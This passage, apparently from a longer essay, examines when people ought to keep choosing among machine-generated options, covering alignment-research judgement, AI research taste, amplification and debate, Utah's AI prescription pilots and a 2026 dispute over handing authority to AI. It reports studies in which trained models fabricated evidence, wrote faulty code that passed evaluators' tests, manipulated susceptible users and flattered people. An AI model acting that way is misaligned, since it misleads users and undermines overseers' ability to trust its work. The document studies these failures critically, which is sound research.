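In *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) accept that OMNI's method works in practice but doubt that it will keep working. The method is based on what a person would want to learn next, and a machine that learns differently might gain more from learning something else. They also doubt that a language model can tell promising ideas from dead ends in fields that human intuition hasn't reached.

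Their own approach starts from the idea that learning is a form of compression. The total length of a description is

L(model) + L(data, given the model).

Suppose someone records how long a ball takes to fall from a thousand different heights. Without a theory, they have to store every height and every time. Once they know the law of falling bodies, they can replace the times with the law and some small measurement errors. An observation is interesting if it reduces the total amount they have to store, which random static never does.

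With this measure, nobody knows the saving until they have done the work, so Herrmann and Schmidhuber ask whether past savings predict future ones. They write K^r(x) for the length of the shortest program that produces the data x in at most *r* steps. A program that contains a million digits of π is fast but about a million digits long, while one that calculates them is tiny but takes more steps. As *r* increases, K^r(x) therefore stays near a million digits for a while and then drops sharply, and each such drop represents a discovery.

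They prove, under their assumptions, that the chance of another drop falls exponentially with the time since the last one. Experiments with three very simple kinds of computer confirmed the pattern. In practice, this would mean staying with questions that have recently produced discoveries and leaving those that no longer do.

This seems reasonable on average, though it would have counted against Fermat's Last Theorem for much of the 350 years before its proof. The theorem behind this idea also concerns strings of data, and research questions may behave differently. More importantly, a question can contain many undiscovered patterns and still not be worth studying. For example, a theory of which customers enter a bakery left foot first might compress a lot of data. Measuring how much is left to learn can therefore help people choose among questions that somebody already cares about, but it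 can't identify those questions.

### Correct proofs that give little insight

Mathematicians often work on a question for more than its answer. Klowden and Tao point out that AI systems can increasingly prove theorems without the reasoning that people use to discover and understand a proof. In their account, a good proof establishes its conclusion and also shows readers which steps were most important, which ideas were new and which parts were routine. Readers can use this information, which the formal rules of logic don't record, to guess where else the method might apply.

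The four-colour theorem, a well-known example, says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it by having a computer check nearly 2,000 cases. The proof achieved its stated aim, but it disappointed many mathematicians because it didn't give a simple reason why four colours are enough.

A search that selects proofs only by whether Lean accepts them does not favor proofs that explain more. Penalizing length would help a little, but a short proof can also be obscure. Without explanatory proofs, it is harder to decide what to ask next, because mathematicians get many of their questions from understanding why the last result is true.

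A famous open problem is therefore partly a proxy for the understanding that people expect to gain by solving it. The Clay Institute chose its prize problems partly to emphasise the value of working on the deepest questions in mathematics. In September 2026, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, more than two dozen Fields Medal winners signed a declaration arguing that AI companies' push to solve problems as a benchmark harms mathematics. Gusev and Bernal Neira, who report the declaration, disagree that aiming AI at famous problems is harmful in itself. They also expect it to happen with or without approval, because anyone with access to the models can do it. Both positions are compatible with Klowden and Tao's point, since mathematicians can still study a machine's proof for insight, though they may have less reason to once the problem is officially solved.

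### Who should judge alignment research?

Alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, is a hard case for automatic selection. In *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates empirical work, which people can check partly by its results, from conceptual work, which relies on argument. Whether a new training method makes a model cheat less on programming tests is an empirical question, which a team can investigate by counting how often the model cheats. A conceptual question might be whether good behaviour in tests is evidence of how a much more capable system will behave once nobody can correct it.

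People arguably have to evaluate conceptual work themselves. Suppose a search produces thousands of arguments that a method will keep a self-modifying system safe, and a learned evaluator ranks them. Nobody can test the conclusion without building the system, and by then it may be too late to fix a mistake. The search will favour whichever arguments the evaluator scores highest, and those could contain subtle errors. The evaluator's own reliability may also depend on the methods under discussion, in which case its ranking would rest on part of what the arguments are meant to establish. A person who reads an argument can question a premise that no rubric mentions.

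The reply is that people are poor judges of such work too. Experts disagree about it, clever arguments can persuade them, and they can't read thousands of papers. AI systems could help by attacking each argument and showing people which step is in dispute. Researchers could also test AI judges on old controversies that later evidence has settled. Carlsmith himself sees automated empirical research as a possible route to safely automating conceptual research.

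This reply makes a good case for giving human judges more help but a weaker one for replacing them, because validating an AI judge on conceptual questions requires some verdicts that people already trust. Old controversies can supply only a few of these and may differ from the new questions in ways that matter.

Even empirical proposals are hard to judge in advance. In August 2026, Anthropic published TASTE, a benchmark of 92 pairs of proposals for empirical AI safety research. Experienced researchers decided which proposal in each pair was better. Although Anthropic focused on cases where people could agree, it estimates that another researcher would make the same choice only 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 did so 60% of the time.

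Guessing would score 50% on average, and with 92 pairs, chance could move a result by about 10 percentage points either way, so Fable 5's score is barely distinguishable from guessing. The human verdicts may also be a weak standard. In the online discussion of *TASTE*, one reader calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and said that Fable 5 had used little reasoning and couldn't search the web. The researchers and the model might both do better with more time. The benchmark also measures agreement with researchers' preferences, so a model can score well even if none of the proposals would succeed.

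### How long the bottleneck will last

Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* (2026) presents setting direction as the main part of AI research that people still have to do. The company reported that by May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase. According to *Reading Anthropic on Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a commentary on the essay, Anthropic considers research taste and alignment the parts that remain hardest for AI.

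Anthropic expects research to speed up a great deal even if this never changes. Suppose direction-setting takes up 5% of researchers' time and AI does the rest almost instantly. The same people could then direct up to 20 times as many projects. They couldn't direct more without spending less time on each decision, so their judgement would limit the pace of research.

Others expect the limit to disappear because models' taste is improving too. *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack* cites a comparison in which Anthropic had models propose the next step in real research sessions. Claude Opus 4.7's proposal was judged better than the researcher's in 50% of cases, and a Claude Mythos model's in 60%. TasteVal's three-month doubling time also suggests that taste is improving. When Jaffe and Sherburn put that doubling time into an existing forecasting model, the median date for superintelligence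 moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of an AI model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%.

Tactical taste is improving quickly, and strategic taste may not stay out of reach. But the improvement so far is in choosing the next step of a research session, within a project that somebody has already judged worth doing. Jaffe and Sherburn warn that their forecast is an upper bound if the ability to pick problems improves more slowly than the abilities they measured. Nobody can yet say whether it does, because establishing a trend takes repeated measurements, and the benchmark that Chen and colleagues proposed for noticing stale objectives doesn't exist yet. Even a model that trained its own successor wouldn't show that models can pick problems, since people could still have decided what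 the successor should be good at.

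## Four reasons for keeping people in the selecting role

People can set the direction of a search and still leave the selecting to a machine. Suppose a hospital uses an evolutionary search to write its nurses' rota, with a score that rewards rotas needing less overtime. The head nurse says that a person should choose the rota. She could have any of four reasons:

- Preference: the nurses care which shifts they work, so a good rota is partly whatever they like.
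- Trust: no program can yet tell a safe rota from a dangerous one reliably enough.
- Auditing: the score may omit something important, such as whether new nurses ever share a shift with experienced ones.
- Authority: the nurses' contract gives them the right to approve changes to their hours.

All four reasons lead to the same demand, that people keep doing the selecting, so people often don't say which one they mean. The difference matters because a reliable safety checker would answer the argument from trust but not the one based on the contract.

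In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) gave two of these reasons in a letter about a pilot in which the company Doctronic used AI to renew prescriptions. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The board warned that patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years without an assessment, which is an argument from trust. It also objected that the state had gone ahead without consulting it, which concerns authority. Good safety data could have resolved the first concern but not the second.

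### An evaluator that predicts every verdict

A thought experiment helps separate the four reasons. Suppose the hospital had an evaluator that could predict without error how anyone would judge any rota if they had enough time and information to consider it properly. Would the head nurse still have a reason to insist that a person do the selecting?

The argument from trust would disappear, since the predictor never gets a verdict wrong. But the hospital would have to establish that it had such a predictor by comparing its verdicts with people's. If the predictor got 3,000 verdicts right in a row, the hospital could be 95% confident that its error rate was below about 1 in 1,000. A search that tried a million rotas might still come across as many as 1,000 that the predictor misjudged, and it would tend to keep the overrated ones. The 3,000 test cases would also have to resemble the rotas that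 the search later produced. So people would still have to test the predictor, though they would no longer choose the rotas.

Where the reason is preference, the nurses would no longer have to look at any rotas, but they would remain the source of the standard because the predictor only predicts what they want. One objection is that people sometimes discover what they want by choosing. The bakery owner who notices that a loaf looks like a sunrise might have stayed with the loaf if the logos had appeared in another order. If so, she has no single considered verdict to predict. The predictor could work out her choice for every possible order, but someone would have to pick the order.

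People may also value making the choice themselves, as when someone picks a present for a friend. The predictor would predict that the person wants to choose, and the right response would be to let them. This is a good reason for human selection where people enjoy or value choosing, but it doesn't apply to tasks like comparing a million rotas, which few nurses would want to do.

Even with the predictor, somebody has to audit selection by comparing its results with outcomes that the criterion leaves out. The hospital could use the predictor to estimate whether the nurses, on reflection, would object to a score based on overtime, but considered verdicts can be wrong about the facts. Dairy breeders, for example, wrongly expected better management to protect fertility. A perfect predictor of their verdicts in 1964 would have repeated that mistake, which people discovered only from the cows' breeding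 records.

If a verdict isn't properly considered until the person knows all the consequences, as a defender of the predictor could argue, then the predictor would have to forecast the consequences of every candidate. That requires a model of the world as well as a model of people. Such a predictor would remove most of the argument from auditing, but nothing like it exists. Lo and Zhao argue that independent evaluation has to keep pace as systems take more control of their own improvement.

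The predictor barely weakens authority as a reason for keeping people in the selecting role. Even a perfect opinion poll couldn't replace an election, because a vote gives the winner the right to govern as well as showing what voters want. Similarly, a surgeon who is certain that a patient will agree to an operation still has to ask.

There are three objections to relying on authority. First, people who have a right to decide can usually delegate it. The nurses could vote to let the predictor write the rota for a year and keep their authority, as long as they could take the power back. Second, approval can be a formality. A manager who signs off 300 rotas in an hour is legally responsible for them but has no real influence on them. Third, a bad decision may harm other people. If the nurses' favourite rota endangered patients, their right to approve their own hours wouldn't be enough to justify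 using it.

| Reason | What remains with a perfect predictor | Matching human task |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | People are still the source of the standard, and may want to choose for its own sake | Stating the criterion, or supplying verdicts that a model can learn |
| Trust | Testing the predictor | Choosing among variants until an evaluator passes the tests |
| Auditing | Comparing results with outcomes outside the criterion | Auditing the criterion |
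| Authority | Nearly everything, though people can delegate | Approving release |

Strictly speaking, only choosing among variants is human selection, and trust is a reason to give people that task only until a good enough evaluator exists. People can do the other tasks before or after the search. Chen and colleagues make a related distinction between a "human-in-the-loop", who reviews every change, and a "closed loop", in which a system generates, validates and applies its improvements without human review. Auditing the criterion and approving release fall between these two, in the human-on-the-loop arrangement.

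### Goals that a person can't judge

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) divides tasks differently, by what can supply the signal that trains an AI system. For some goals, such as winning a game, a program can compute the signal. For others, such as driving well, a person has to judge. A third group of tasks, such as designing a transit system, is "beyond human scale", meaning that one person can neither do the task nor understand it well enough to judge how well an AI system has done it.

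This division depends on who can judge, so it corresponds most closely to trust. It also covers part of preference, because a driving instructor and a bakery owner can both give verdicts that no formula supplies. But another instructor could show that the first misjudged a driver, and nobody could similarly correct the bakery owner about which logo she likes.

Auditing applies to all three groups. A program could score GenProg's repairs by running tests on them, but those tests accepted an empty list as sorted. Authority doesn't depend on ability. A program could apply a sentencing formula, but the law may still require a judge to pass the sentence. No single resident can assess a whole transit system, but the residents may have the right to decide whether to build it.

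The argument from trust is harder to make for goals beyond human judgement. A person stays in the selecting role because no machine is reliable, but for these goals the person isn't reliable either. Christiano and colleagues note that people might eventually judge such work by its results, such as how much an economy grew under a policy, but waiting years for each verdict is too slow to guide a search. Designers tend to use a short-term proxy instead. Christiano and colleagues warn that if the proxy is users' reported satisfaction, a system may learn to keep up false appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings.

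### When people approve of the wrong answers

Later experiments have confirmed that warning. In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues studied models trained with rewards for answers that people were likely to approve of. The models answered questions about long passages and wrote short programs. People had 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether each result was correct, and the researchers compared their judgments with the true answers.

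Training made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs. The trained models learned to invent or select evidence for wrong answers, and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests people were likely to try. The models were small even for 2024, and evaluators with more time would probably have caught more errors. But a search produces thousands of candidates, so a human selector rarely has more time for each one.

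In another 2024 study, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained models on feedback from simulated users. When only 2% of these users were open to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and manipulate those few while behaving well with everyone else. A developer who inspected a random sample of conversations could easily have missed this.

OpenAI had a similar problem with a real product in April 2025, when it released an update that made ChatGPT flatter users and endorse doubtful ideas. It began to withdraw the update within days. The following month, it explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had been keeping flattery in check. Its automatic tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off,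 but OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded well.

People noticed the fault, but the company gave more weight to other people's ratings. A quick thumbs-up is itself a proxy for a considered verdict, and in this case it was a poor one.

Users don't necessarily learn to dislike flattery, either. In 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. They also ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives. Those who talked to a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, but they rated its answers as better and were more willing to use it again. Selecting models by such ratings would favour the flattering model, even though it left people worse off.

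These failures are the human version of optimizing against a biased judge. People can also tire after a few rounds of choosing, and Dawes's evidence suggests that they are worse than simple formulas at combining measurements. All of this weakens the argument from trust. That argument depends on human selectors doing better than the available machine when a search is optimizing against them, so good judgement under calm conditions isn't enough to support it. People's authority to choose is unaffected, since voters keep their right to vote even if they are easy to flatter.

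### Giving the judge an assistant

One reply is to have AI systems help people judge. Christiano and colleagues proposed an early version called iterated amplification, which repeats four steps:

1. A person receives a question that is too hard to answer alone and breaks it into smaller ones.
2. Several copies of the current AI system answer the smaller questions.
3. The person combines their answers into an answer to the original question.
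4. The AI system learns to produce that combined answer directly, so that it can help with harder questions in the next round.

For example, a person comparing two bus networks could have one copy work out how many homes are near a stop, another how long it takes to reach the hospital, and a third what each network costs. The person would still decide how much a shorter journey is worth. Christiano and colleagues think a person has to be involved because what counts as a good answer is implicit in how the person combines the parts.

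Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five artificial problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. It worked almost as well as training on correct answers, and it needed tens of thousands of examples of how to break a question down, compared with tens of millions of solved examples for ordinary training. But as they point out, a hand-written program broke the questions down in place of a person, so the experiments showed that the training could be stable but didn't show whether people can break down real questions.

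A related method has two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a judge. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues tested this with questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. This task was considerably easier than judging a transit system, because the questions had known answers and the debaters could quote from the story.

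AI-assisted judging assumes that people can divide the work into parts they can check, and that no important fault appears only in the whole. Each check must also be very reliable, because if a verdict depends on 20 of them, each with an independent 98% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is only 67%. The method also assumes that the assistants don't share the fault they are supposed to find. Two copies of the same model may overlook the same error, or one may persuade the judge that the other's sound criticism is mistaken.

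The method is most useful for trust and auditing. It can't give anyone a right to decide, but it could make an existing right more meaningful, since residents who understand the main differences between two bus networks can make an informed choice instead of just signing a form.

### Utah's acne prescriptions

In October 2026, Utah allowed the company Nolla Health, in a pilot, to use AI to issue new prescriptions for mild to moderate acne without a person deciding each case. The pilot doesn't involve evolutionary search, but it raises the same question of when a person must approve a machine's choice.

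Patients fill in their medical history and scan their faces with an app. The AI scores the acne and picks a treatment from a list of eight creams and similar products. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) sets out three stages of review, as the company described them.

| Patients | What physicians review | Reason it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|
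| First 100 | Two physicians approve every prescription before it reaches the patient | Trust, and authority over each prescription |
| Up to the 500th | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | Trust |
| All later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with an escalation or side effect | Auditing, and a continuing check on trust |

For the first 100 patients, the physicians act as selectors, because they can stop any prescription before it goes out. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) reports that in the later stages, certain cases still go to a physician before the AI prescribes. In the other cases, a review afterwards can help later patients but not the one who has already received the cream.

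The AI can move to the next stage only if it agrees with the physicians at least 95% of the time, no serious adverse events occur, and the state approves in writing. Holland & Knight adds that the AI may not miss a single "hard stop", a patient who isn't suitable for the drug and whom it should refer to a physician at once. The first stage must last at least four weeks and the second at least eight.

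The agreement target is a modest version of the thought experiment, since Utah is testing whether the AI can predict physicians' verdicts. A test with 100 prescriptions is fairly informative, because an AI whose true agreement rate was 90% would have only about a 6% chance of reaching 95 out of 100. But if the physicians see the AI's choice before making their own, they may accept treatments they wouldn't have picked, which would raise the measured agreement rate.

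The safety target is much weaker evidence. If the AI caused serious harm to 3% of patients, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none among the first 100. By the same standard, 500 patients without serious harm would still leave a rate of about 0.6% possible. That may be acceptable for acne creams, whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. For a drug that could kill, Utah would need far more patients before it could reasonably withdraw the physicians. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, the company had tested the system on more than 10,000 cases beforehand, which provides evidence about agreement but doesn't show how real patients respond.

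The 100 patients are also spread across eight medicines, so the physicians will see an average of 12 or 13 prescriptions for each. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* describes a stricter rule in Utah's earlier renewal pilot. Physicians had to check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the AI could act alone, and then reviewed about 10%. Counting each class separately makes it harder for good results with one drug to hide bad results with another.

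In a May letter to the state, the consumer group Public Citizen (2026) objected to pilots of this kind because they make human review occasional instead of continuous. The objection has some force for rare mistakes. Suppose the AI makes a particular mistake in 1 out of 200 prescriptions and issues 1,000 a month. A full review would cover about five such mistakes, but a 10% sample would have only about a 39% chance of including even one. Reviewing every side effect should help, but only with mistakes that produce noticeable symptoms.

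Auditing a sample of cases can also miss errors that the AI shares with physicians, because the reviewing physician compares the AI with ordinary medical practice, which may be wrong. If dermatologists prescribed a certain cream too often, an AI that always agreed with them would too. Detecting such an error requires evidence of how patients fare. Nolla has patients check in weekly, and it must send the state monthly reports that include any outcomes it has observed. Utah has also arranged for outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*).

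Human authority doesn't shrink at the same rate as human review. For its pilot of AI-written acne prescriptions, Utah waived the rule that only licensed professionals can prescribe. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that each prescription will still carry a clinician's name even though no person writes it, which makes the clinician's approval nearly empty. The real decisions now belong to the state, which must approve each move to lighter review, and to the patients, who must consent and can message a physician at any time.

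The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also limits what Nolla gains from the state's permission. It runs for a year, forbids Nolla to suggest that Utah endorses the product, and prevents the company from disclaiming liability for harm. This time, Nolla met the licensing board's members before the pilot began, and a physician chosen by the board oversees the reviews. These steps address the complaint about consultation, which sampling could not have addressed.

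### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, the leaders of several AI companies argued publicly about authority on a much larger scale. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. People who hold this view often compare it to self-driving cars, arguing that it makes sense for people to drive much less once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers.

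The car argument is a good answer to the argument from trust if the statistics are sound. It is much weaker against the argument about authority, because passengers in a self-driving car still choose where to go, and a legislature decides whether such cars may use the roads.

Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Neither named Anthropic, but Mills presents their remarks as aimed at the views of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the 2018 paper on amplification. In February, Amodei had told the *New York Times* that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would want to turn decisions over to AI.

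Amodei replied on the day the article appeared that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces his post. He compared government by AI to autocracy, whose supporters have always claimed that it makes better or faster decisions. Even if that were true, he wrote, society should not give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. His argument therefore rests on who should have authority, regardless of whether the AI's decisions are better.

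He distinguished governing from particular tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. His view on tasks was mixed. Two of his reasons for caution concerned trust. AI systems that build their successors with too little supervision might improve faster than people can control, and people may not be able to trust AI work on alignment. A third reason was preference, since people will want to do some things themselves. A further reason, that people may lose their jobs to automation too quickly, concerns the effects on others and would apply even to a perfect evaluator.

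Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, suggests the executives may disagree less in practice than their language implies. Altman has also called a gradual handover a terrible idea, and Amodei wrote that rival companies sell similar products while repeating slogans about human control. Axios stood by its report.

The distinction between governing and completing a task makes the February remark easier to reconcile with the November one, since a safety-critical decision may be a task. But some decisions are hard to classify as one or the other. In a 2024 essay, Amodei described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think it makes sense to reward in people, perhaps using principles derived from human values. Calculating payments under rules that a legislature has passed is a task, but deciding what deserves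 a reward looks much more like governing.

In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Connor Williams (2026) argues that support for a handover can reasonably be inferred from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other leaders at Anthropic. In *Being Against Handoverism*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues that most AI companies know a handover is deeply unwanted but have no better plan. The only alternative he considers no worse is not building superintelligent AI.

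People could also lose authority without voting to give it up. In OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, Dean Ball imagines a business whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and allocate capital better than any human competitor. Ball heads strategic futures at OpenAI but was giving his own views. If human involvement only slows the business down, its owners have a strong incentive to stop interfering, and competition puts the same pressure on every other firm. Each step could count as completing a task in Amodei's sense. The owners could still legally overrule their systems, but doing so might lose them the business.
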